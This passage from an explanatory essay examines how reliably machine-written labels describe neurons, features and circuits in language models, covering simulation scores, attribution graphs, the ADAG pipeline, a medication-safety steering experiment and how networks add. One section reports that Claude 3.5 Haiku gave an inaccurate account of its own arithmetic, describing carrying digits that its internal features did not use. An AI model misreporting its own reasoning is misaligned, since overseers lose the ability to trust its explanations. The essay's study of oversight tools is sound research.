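Huang and colleagues applied both to 300 of the best labels from Bills and colleagues, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences that fit each label, and searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. In other words, the neuron stayed inactive on about a third of the inputs that matched its label, and half of the inputs that did activate it didn't match. Some of the errors are hard to anticipate from the label:

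| Label | Active, as expected | Inactive, though the label fits | Active, though the label doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | A sentence about Philadelphia |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | "revamp the website" |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | "gave the doorknob a twist" |

The neuron that is active only on "2000" helps explain how such labels got high scores. Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten excerpts, the five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it. The rest of the time, a label with a precision of 0.5 can get a perfect score. Among the 300 labels, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, which combines precision and recall. All 300 scores were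 between 0.8 and 1, so a strong correlation would have been hard to find. Still, an overseer has little reason to trust a label scoring 0.95 more than one scoring 0.85.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether labels identify the neurons that affect the model's answers. The model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, replacing its activity with its activity on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran tests like this on sets of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times and locations. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did only slightly better than chance.

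The relevant neurons did exist, because the effects were much larger when the researchers chose neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. This method had an advantage because it used the test inputs, but the researchers still found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer. The failure therefore has at least two causes. The labels pick out the wrong neurons, and single neurons are probably too small a unit for a causal claim.

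Labels can also be vague or ambiguous. More than 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that labels might be better written in a programming language. This would remove much of the ambiguity, but most overseers would need someone to translate the program back into a sentence.

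### Running part of a model on its labels

To test a label inside the subject model, researchers can have a language model read it and supply the activity that it seems to describe. Bills and colleagues defined a score for single neurons on this principle:

ablation score = 1 − (change in the model's predictions with simulated activity ÷ change with average activity)

A label scores 1 if replacing the neuron's real activity with the simulated activity leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it does no better than fixing the neuron at its average. This score took a lot of computation, so the paper mostly used the correlation between simulated and real activity, which it found to be a reasonable proxy.

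In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced part of a language model with predictions made from written labels. They first trained a transcoder to stand in for the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small model. A transcoder is a wider network that imitates an MLP layer using features, only a few of which are active at once. This one had 32,768 features, with 32 active on any token. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each feature. A second model, Llama 3 8B, then read each label with a passage of text and rated from 0 to 9 how strongly the last token fit the label. Paulo and Belrose replaced the features' real activity with these predictions and measured how well Pythia predicted the next token. Rating every feature on 10,000 passages took about 327 million predictions.

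The raw predictions were far too high, so the researchers calibrated them. For each feature, they kept the ranking of the predictions but adjusted the values to match how often and how strongly the feature is active in ordinary text. An average feature is active on about one token in a thousand, so calibration sets nearly all of its predictions to zero.

They expressed the damage by comparing the altered model with earlier versions of Pythia, saved partway through training:

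| What replaces the MLP | Performs about as well as Pythia after |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activity | 25% of training |
| Transcoder with calibrated predictions from labels | 10–15% of training |
| Zeros | About the same as calibrated predictions |
| Transcoder with uncalibrated predictions from labels | Almost no training |

Much of the damage came from replacing the MLP with the transcoder, before anyone wrote a label. Using the labels then removed most of the remaining benefit, since predicting no activity at all would have done only slightly worse. Replacing the features whose labels scored best did less harm than replacing random features, which was worse than setting them to zero. A similar experiment with a sparse autoencoder gave similar results.

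The main problem was specificity, the share of inactive features that the simulator correctly predicts to be inactive. It was about 80%, so with 32,768 features the simulator wrongly activates over 6,500 on every token, alongside at most 32 correct ones. At 99%, there would still be about 330 false activations, ten times the number of features that should be active. Specificity would have to reach about 99.9% for the false activations to no longer outnumber the real ones. Calibration removes most of the false activations, but it also removes many of the correct ones.

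The comparison with zeros is probably somewhat too harsh. When Paulo and Belrose calibrated the predictions to the feature activity on the test passages, the labels beat zeros, and they expect that a larger calibration sample would have a similar effect. The experiment also tests a label and its reader together. Paulo and Belrose attribute the result to a lack of detail in the labels, and better-scoring labels led to more accurate predictions, but a stronger reader than Llama 3 8B might have got more out of the same sentences. But a person who reads a label has no calibration data, so the uncalibrated result may be closer to an overseer's position. An overseer would then probably expect a feature to be active far more often than it is.

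### Labels for what a feature does

An overseer usually cares more about what a feature does to the output than about when it is active. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active on text about business and competition but makes words about war more likely. The combination suggests that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The label "business competition" would accurately describe the inputs, but someone who turned the feature up would get text about war.

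Gur-Arieh and colleagues generate output-based labels in two ways. One converts the feature's direction into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary with a single matrix multiplication. The other amplifies the feature and records which words' logits change most. To score a label, they have the model continue open-ended prompts such as "I think" while they amplify the feature, then repeat this with two random features. A language model then picks which of the three sets of text matches the label, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

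Labels based on top-activating text were better at predicting inputs, and output-based labels were better at predicting outputs, by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results. But even with the better labels, the judge chose the wrong text about a third of the time for features of the residual stream and about half the time for features of MLP layers. The test is also fairly lenient, since a vague label only has to fit better than two random features.

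The researchers compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a broader version of the input label, for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear connection. A label that covers only inputs would therefore often mislead someone planning to steer the feature.

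Output-based labels can also help researchers find inputs that activate a feature when their sample contains none. Some features look "dead" because nothing in the researchers' dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts for 1,850 such features in Gemma-2 2B, based on the words that each feature affects. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream and 9% of those from MLP layers. Most of the activated features needed only one suitable word after the beginning-of-text marker.

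*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced another causal test, intervention scoring, which measures how interpretable the effects of changing a feature are. It could explain some features that other methods missed. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, intervention scores in that work correlated negatively with several input-based scores. Choosing labels by their input scores could therefore favour features whose effects are harder to describe.

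### Features with several meanings

A single label assumes that a feature has a single meaning. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, check this by looking at what activates the feature. They sample 100 texts from across its range of activity and trace which earlier features and attention heads contributed on each text. They then group texts with similar contributors, using this measure:

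overlap = contributors that two texts share ÷ contributors to either text

In Gemma-2-2B, features in the first layer averaged 1.05 groups, and features in layer 7 averaged 4.5. The number depends partly on the settings of the grouping method, but a typical feature in layer 7 seems to become active for several reasons. Tracing also revealed patterns that were not apparent from the words on which a feature was most active. One feature in layer 12 was active on people and things with no obvious common theme, but its contributors showed that it responds to references to something already mentioned, often marked by words such as "the", "this" or "former".

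A language model describes each group separately and then merges the descriptions into one. Merging brings back some of the original problem, because an overseer who sees only the merged label may not realise it covers four or five different triggers.

The same researchers also tried deriving labels from the model's weights, without sample texts. This worked for 59% of features in GPT-2 small, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. These were mainly features that respond to particular words regardless of context.

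Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that all the methods they compared, including older ones, scored poorly on whether amplifying a feature changed the output as its label implied. They attribute this to redundancy in the model and suggest testing groups of features or whole circuits instead. If they are right, many of the labels may be accurate, but an overseer who adjusts one feature because of its label should expect little change in the output.

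### How far the scores can be trusted

Researchers have begun to test the scores as well as the labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen and Yan, 2025) found that many common scores stayed the same after massive changes to the concept labels. An overseer cannot use such a score to check whether a feature has the right label.

Studies that pay people to rate neuron labels typically show them only the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, according to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026). Raters therefore cannot notice inputs that fit the label but leave the neuron inactive. In that paper, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues used three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, and they expect an error of 20% to 25% in the resulting correlation. Each label cost about $2.20 to check, so checking one for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost around $676,000.

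In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) found that most automated scores still measured correlation rather than causal effect. They also warned that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the label. They recommended a shared benchmark of components with agreed descriptions for comparing scoring methods. As of November 2025, they considered the automatic description of whole circuits an open problem. Pipelines such as the one by Arora and colleagues have since started to label groups of neurons within a circuit.

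## Attribution graphs with machine-written labels

Even an accurate label for a feature doesn't show what influences the feature or what it influences. An attribution graph shows both for a single prompt by tracing how the active features led to a particular output token. Anthropic published the best-known version of the method in March 2025, and its researchers labeled and grouped the features by hand. ADAG, the pipeline by Arora and colleagues, automates both steps, so an overseer can receive a description of a circuit that no person has examined.

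### How researchers build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph in five steps:

1. They train a transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers using features. Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP. Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model.
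2. For one prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, in the form of error nodes. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. On this prompt, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. They draw a graph whose nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens.
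4. They prune the graph, removing the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output. This includes indirect influence through other nodes.
5. They merge features with similar roles into supernodes and give each one a short name.

The strength of a connection from feature A to feature B is a simple product:

influence of A on B = activity of A × weight of the connection from A to B

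With the attention patterns fixed, the influences on a feature add up to its activity, as long as the total passes the feature's threshold. A researcher can therefore calculate what share of that activity came from each source.

### What the steps discard

| Step | What it discards | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model | Computation that the features fail to capture | Same top token as the original on about 50% of test prompts (small research model) |
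| Error nodes | The origin and meaning of the missing activity | Reconstruction error of about 11.5% (small research model) or 21.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Fixed attention | Why the model attended to one word and not another | Not measured |
| Pruning | Weak nodes and connections | About 10 times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer connections, for about 20% less behaviour explained |
| Supernodes | Differences between the merged features | Deliberately not measured |

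The 50% figure comes from prompts that the small model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it leaves out the easiest cases. The error nodes make up for the mismatch on any one prompt, but nothing in the graph leads into them, so tracing stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

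Holding attention fixed can leave a graph with nothing interesting in it. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features active on the option marked B, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. An overseer could read an accurate sentence based on this graph and learn nothing about how the model identified the correct year. The graphs also show only active features by default, so they miss cases where a feature's inactivity matters, such as when the model recognises a name and suppresses a "can't answer" feature.

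Pruning makes a graph smaller but less complete. Researchers can at least measure the loss with a completeness score, which reflects how much of the influence on important nodes the graph accounts for. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and stricter pruning left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. Many pruned graphs still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

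The final simplification, from a pruned graph to a diagram of a few boxes, has no such score. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams deliberately leave out necessary but "boring" parts. How features are grouped into boxes also depends on the prompt. In a graph for a question about Michael Jordan's sport, one box includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Including it is reasonable if it plays the same role as the box's other features on this prompt, but someone who knew only the box's name wouldn't expect the feature to be active anywhere else.

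Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that their published examples are the successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal and concerns a 2024 model, but a researcher using this method may be able to give an overseer a good explanation for only one in four worrying outputs. A language model asked to summarise the graphs for the rest would probably write equally fluent sentences.

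### From the Dallas graph to "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin"

In one of the successes, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether the model works out the state first or has simply memorised the answer. They found evidence of both. A natural summary of the graph is "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin", which keeps one of several paths:

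| Path in the simplified graph | Does the sentence keep it? |
|---|---|
| Dallas features, with some help from "state" features, activate Texas features | Yes, except for the help from "state" |
| "Capital" features activate features that make the model name a capital | No |
| Texas and "say a capital" features together raise "Austin" directly | Only Texas |
| The same two groups also raise "Austin" through "say Austin" features | No |
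| Dallas features activate "say Austin" features without going through Texas | No |

The path in the last row is the shortcut. The sentence omits it, so the model appears to rely entirely on two-step reasoning. An overseer who wanted to know whether the model reasons or remembers would not learn that it does both.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas step is real and affects the answer.

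Such tests mostly confirm the direction of an effect. The researchers often have to push features to a negative multiple of their normal activity because setting them to zero changes too little. Ameisen and colleagues typically report results for the layer where the intervention works best. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. The graph's predictions were fairly good for nearby layers and much worse for distant ones. The claim "Texas features promote Austin" is therefore well supported, but a claim about how much would need its own experiment.

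Each attribution graph also covers only one prompt. In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced a joint follow-up by researchers from five organisations, which described attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model found the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it can't directly show how the model stores facts about capitals. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tested which features carry over when one city replaces another. It reported 64% transfer for features in early layers, while later features that promote a particular word were specific to the answer. Saying that the model goes from city to state to capital may therefore be a fair outline for many cities, even though the features that produce the final word change.

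### How ADAG gets from neurons to a label

Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping features and found none that worked for all their purposes. ADAG is meant to automate both the grouping and the labeling. It traces neurons instead of transcoder features, an approach based on earlier work by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's behaviour on grammatical agreement. Because neurons are part of the model itself, the graph needs no error nodes for a transcoder's mistakes. The method still treats attention patterns as given, and it drops every neuron whose estimated influence is below 0.5% of the combined logits of the top five output tokens.

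ADAG then calculates an attribution profile for each neuron on each prompt. The profile has two parts:

input attribution of a token = the token's embedding × the neuron's sensitivity to that embedding

output contribution to a token = the neuron's activity × the sensitivity of that token's logit to the neuron

The first part measures which words in the prompt made the neuron active, and the second measures which possible answers it raised or lowered. The usual method, looking at the text around a neuron's strongest activity, can miss both. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

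ADAG then groups neurons whose profiles are similar. It compares their input attributions and output contributions separately, replaces negative similarities with zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities. If two neurons respond to the same words, with an input similarity of 0.9, but push the answer in opposite directions, with an output similarity of −0.8, a simple average gives 0.05, while ADAG's measure gives 0. If the output similarity were 0.3 instead, ADAG's measure would be 0.45.

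The harmonic mean keeps neurons with opposite effects in separate clusters, so averaging doesn't cancel out their effects. With 64 clusters, practically no pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite contributions, compared with 10% to 23% for standard clustering methods. However, the clusters are not very distinct, scoring 0.19 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers also choose the number of clusters by hand, and a different number would give an overseer a different list of parts.

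Each cluster then gets two descriptions, one of the inputs that activate it and one of the outputs it affects. Language models write several candidates for each description, and the software keeps the one with the highest simulation score, which measures how well the description predicts the profile. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the descriptions of all the clusters, usually along with example texts, and gives each cluster a label of one to three words. It puts the label inside "not[...]" if the cluster mainly suppresses something.

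### The scores belong to the descriptions

Arora and colleagues compared machine-written descriptions with human ones for eight groups of neurons that researchers had selected by hand for the Dallas prompt. An expert wrote the human descriptions using the same information as the language model, and a language model scored both sets.

| Group | Inputs, human | Inputs, machine | Outputs, human | Outputs, machine |
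|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| State | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

For inputs, the human and the machine each won on four groups. For outputs, the machine won on seven and tied on one. The comparison favours the machine because the software kept the best of 20 machine-written descriptions, using the same kind of score that then decided the winner. It also involved only one expert. Still, the result suggests that machine-written descriptions can be about as useful as human ones to a language model predicting these profiles.

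The score doesn't cover the label, although the label is the part an overseer is most likely to read. A short label can also look more reliable than the description behind it. The input description for the cluster "Dallas Texas" lists "hard drinks" and "Virginia Beach" alongside Dallas. The one for the cluster "Florida geography" mentions Tucson, Cedar and Birmingham, which don't suggest Florida. That label seems to come from the output description, which mentions Florida and two of its cities. A reader of the label can't tell that one of its two sources was poor.

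### What happens when the clusters are gone

The Dallas ablations show which steps a summary most needs to include. Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" cluster in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct left "Austin" as the top answer at 52.7%, ahead of "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta". "Oklahoma" is probably the start of "Oklahoma City", so the model still seemed to be producing capitals. Zeroing "capital city first token" instead changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%, and pushed "Austin" out of the top five.

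The sentence "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" therefore leaves out the capital cluster, which had a larger effect in this model than the cluster the sentence names. An overseer trying to stop the model from naming Austin would do better to remove the capital cluster, but would have no reason to look for it after reading only that sentence.

The effects also vary between prompts. On a similar question about a city in Georgia, the model gave the wrong answer, "Georgia", a probability of about 63%, and the correct answer, "Atlanta", about 34%. These were the probabilities when the researchers removed clusters that had almost no effect. Zeroing a cluster labeled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer, at 43.6%, as the label would suggest. But on a question about a city in California, zeroing the same cluster cut the probability of the correct answer, "Sacramento", from about 94% to 74.2%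 and made "California" slightly more likely.

Another cluster, "not[southern capitals]", behaved as labeled on the Dallas prompt, where zeroing it made "Austin" slightly more likely. On the Georgia prompt, zeroing it lowered the probability of "Atlanta" to 26.6%. The cluster's longer description includes state names among the suppressed words, but the label leaves them out. Zeroing the cluster may have helped both "Atlanta" and "Georgia" but helped "Georgia" more, which would explain the drop.

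### One cluster with two labels

The ADAG paper gives labels for the same numbered clusters in its ablation tables and in a full list of descriptions. The two sets rarely match:

| Cluster | Label in the ablation tables | Label in the full list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | western state capitals | Montana capitals |
| 8 | not[factual city answers] | not[Phoenix Arizona] |
| 36 | Los Angeles California | state tokens |
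| 59 | not[southern capitals] | not[major capitals] |

"Alaska Anchorage" is the same in both, and some differences are trivial, such as "Dallas Texas" and "Texas Dallas". Others would lead a reader to expect different behaviour. For cluster 36, "State tokens" suggests that the cluster matters for every question about a state, while "Los Angeles California" suggests that it matters mainly for California. The narrower label better fits the paper's three worked examples, where the cluster appears only in the California circuit.

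Arora and colleagues don't explain the differences, which most likely arose because they ran the labeling step more than once. They say that the model writing the labels normally receives example texts as well as the descriptions, but that some runs leave the examples out. The prompt printed in the paper mentions only the descriptions. Even with identical information, a language model can produce different wording each time. The model also labels all the clusters together and is instructed to make each label distinctive, so each label depends partly on the other clusters.

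The prompt asks for labels that are as specific as possible and name concrete entities, which may encourage labels that are too narrow. When Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on a larger model, Qwen3 32B, they found what they call a broad capitals supernode, labeled "Sacramento S-capitals". Zeroing it cut "Austin" from almost 100% to 1.0%, which few people would predict from a label about Sacramento.

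### Choosing a cluster to remove

The most practical test in the paper concerns harmful medical advice. In the prompt, a user in a hurry has five pills left over from breakfast and has forgotten which one to take next. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes recommends taking all five. Arora and colleagues traced circuits on variants of this prompt, divided the neurons into 20 clusters, then removed or doubled each cluster's activity on the original prompt. They generated 50 replies for each condition and had a language model judge whether each reply was harmful.

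Without any intervention, 28% of the replies were harmful. The researchers who discovered the prompt reported 5.5% with a different judge, so the rate depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Comparisons between conditions scored by the same judge are more informative.

Suppose an overseer wants to make the model safer and has only the labels. "Unsafe pill advice framing" looks like something to remove, and "medication safety deflection" looks like something to keep. A more careful overseer might also ask for the correlation between each cluster's influence and the rate of harmful replies across the prompt variants. Arora and colleagues report both the correlations and the effects of intervening, but they don't compare them with the direction that each label suggests:

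| Label | Removal should, going by the label | Removal should, going by the correlation | Harmful when removed | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | Raise harm | Raise harm (−0.70) | 88% ± 5 | 20% ± 5 |
| medication safety deflection | Raise harm | Raise harm (−0.57) | 0% ± 0 | 38% ± 6 |
| unsafe pill advice framing | Lower harm | Lower harm (+0.24) | 56% ± 6 | 38% ± 6 |
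| urgent medication reminders | Unclear | Raise harm (−0.41) | 0% ± 0 | 52% ± 6 |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | Unclear | Lower harm (+0.71) | 12% ± 4 | 90% ± 5 |

Only "pills safety redirect" behaves as both its label and its correlation suggest. For the clusters in the second and third rows, the label and the correlation agree, but both are wrong about the effect of removing the cluster. An overseer who removed "unsafe pill advice framing" would have doubled the rate of harmful replies, even though the correlation seemed to support removing it.

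These reversals are unlikely to be due to chance. The margins correspond to about one standard error, so a 95% range is roughly twice as wide, and the unsteered rate could plausibly be from about 16% to 40%. The rise from 28% to 56% is about three standard errors. Despite the printed margin of zero, zero harmful replies out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, but that is still far below the unsteered rate. The evidence on doubling is weaker, because the rise from 28% to 38% for both reversed clusters could easily be noise.

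The labels may also not mean what they seem to. "Unsafe pill advice framing" could describe what the cluster detects in the prompt. If detecting it makes the model more cautious, removing the cluster would increase harm, as it did. "Medication safety deflection" could mean deflecting a dangerous request or deflecting a concern about safety. The second reading matches the direction of the cluster's effect, but an overseer can't tell which reading is correct without seeing the intervention.

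Arora and colleagues don't discuss either reversed cluster. They comment on "urgent medication reminders", which they call "medical pronouns" elsewhere in the paper. This cluster is active mainly on the last token before the reply, and they think it is responsible for following instructions in general. If so, removing it prevents harmful advice because the model stops doing what the user asks. All the replies were coherent after the cluster was removed, but they didn't report whether the model remained useful on ordinary requests.

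The mismatches may also come from the experiment's design. The tracing covers only the first token of the reply, so the output descriptions concern how the reply begins. The interventions affect the whole reply, and the judge looks at the advice in it. A cluster that promotes a cautious opening might have a different effect later in the reply. Separately, rewording a prompt changes many clusters at once, so a cluster can correlate with harmful replies without causing them.

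Changing the other 15 clusters tended to have less effect, and some of their labels matched the effects well. Removing "cautious medication hedging" raised the harmful rate to 54%, and removing "cautious medical hedging" raised it to 48%. But an overseer would expect doubling "safety refusal trigger" to produce more refusals, and it raised the harmful rate to 66%. Removal changed the rate for 19 of the 20 clusters, and the correlation correctly predicted the direction of the change for only eight of them, though many of the changes were within the margin of error.

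For ten of the 20 clusters, the harmful rate was above 28% both when the researchers removed the cluster and when they doubled it. Part of this could be chance, since every comparison uses the same 50 unsteered replies, which may have had an unusually low harmful rate. If the pattern is real, a label that describes a cluster as only raising or only lowering the harmful rate can't be right about both interventions. To choose between removing and doubling a cluster, an overseer would need the measured result of each and a test of what else the change does to the model.

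## Addition: several one-sentence accounts of the same skill

A label such as "medication safety deflection" is hard to judge because nobody knows what steps a model should take to give safe medical advice. Addition is an easier test, since everyone knows the right answers and at least one way of reaching them. Even so, researchers have proposed several accounts of how neural networks add. Each fits into a sentence and has experimental support, but some seem to contradict each other.

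### Adding angles

In one of the simplest cases, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This is modular addition, which works like a clock face, where 10 plus 3 is 1. A one-sentence summary of their findings would be "It turns numbers into angles and adds the angles."

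On a 12-hour dial each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, and 30° is the position of 1. The network scores each possible answer c by how close its angle is to the total:

score of c = cos(angle of a + angle of b − angle of c)

The right answer, 1, scores cos 0° = 1. Its neighbour 2 scores 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the dial, scores −1.

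With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be only about 3° apart and would score almost the same. The network therefore uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adds up their scores. A step from one number to the next covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of the 113 positions, depending on the circle. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

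The evidence for this account is unusually good. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits over all possible inputs. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five circles' contribution to the logits, the network's prediction error fell by 70%. When they removed the circles' ten directions from the MLP's output, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

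### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the clock algorithm. They trained similar networks to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59, and found that some used a different method, which they call the pizza algorithm. Both methods place the numbers on a circle, so "It turns numbers into angles and adds the angles" sounds like a fair summary of either.

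A pizza network finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On the 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°. Doubling this gives 30°, the position of 1. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This becomes difficult when the midpoint is close to the centre, and the score reflects that:

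pizza score of c = |cos(half the angle between a and b)| × clock score of c

| Sum on a 12-hour dial | Right answer | Its clock score | Its pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the dial, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a pizza network with a single circle can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8.

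The method a network learns depends on its design. The clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention makes possible. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention pattern so that it no longer depended on the input, the network learned the pizza algorithm, which needs only absolute values. For single circles in that network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as a reasonable result for a simplified account.

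Both networks answered every sum correctly when intact. When each kept only its three main circles, the clock network still got every sum right, but the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91%. With one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely on pairs a certain distance apart. An overseer who had read only that the network adds angles would have no reason to expect errors on those pairs when approving a plan to shrink it.

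The short sentence doesn't fit most of the networks in the study. By a fairly strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them in lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single, more abstract algorithm behind the different circuits. A summary that abstract could be true of many networks, but an engineer would still need to know which version a particular network uses before removing part of it.

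### A rough total and a last digit

Language models learn addition from text. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the Dallas example, also made an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. In one, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths together produce 95.

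The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It wrote that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. The researchers argue that a model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and that it learns to do arithmetic through a separate process.

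The model's false account gives the right answer and could even predict some of the model's mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. If the model instead picks the number ending in 5 closest to its rough total, an estimate of 88 would also produce 85. But forgetting to carry affects only sums that need a carry and always makes the answer too low, whereas a bad estimate could make any sum too high or too low. An overseer who believed the model's account might test only sums with carries.

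The causal evidence for the last-digit path comes partly from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in some academic citations. In one, the model has to predict the year of a journal's volume 36. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995, which the model predicts. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who disabled the feature to stop the model from doing sums could also damage its citations.

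The researchers also plotted which of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 activated individual features. But a graph of one sum can't show what share of those sums the two paths explain.

### Many rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for a mechanism that covers many sums. They studied Llama3-8B in most detail and found similar results in Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They summarize the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers a little more likely. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Their combined effect gives the right answer, 158, the highest total.

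The circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.96, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The score compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit, so a right answer that ranks just below the top still scores well, and 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit solves 96% of problems. Within the circuit, 200 neurons per layer were enough for a high score. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule, counting a match when the problems that most activated a neuron overlapped enough with those the rule describes. The 91% depends on the rule types, which the researchers defined by hand.

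They also tested the rules by switching off all the neurons for one type of rule. This lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and generally did less damage to other problems. The remaining accuracy came partly from other rules that supported the same answer.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. They found more matching neurons for the wrong ones, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. Adding rules would therefore be a poor way to fix these errors, even though "bag of heuristics" suggests that the model makes mistakes when it has no rule for a problem.

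### Rotating a helix

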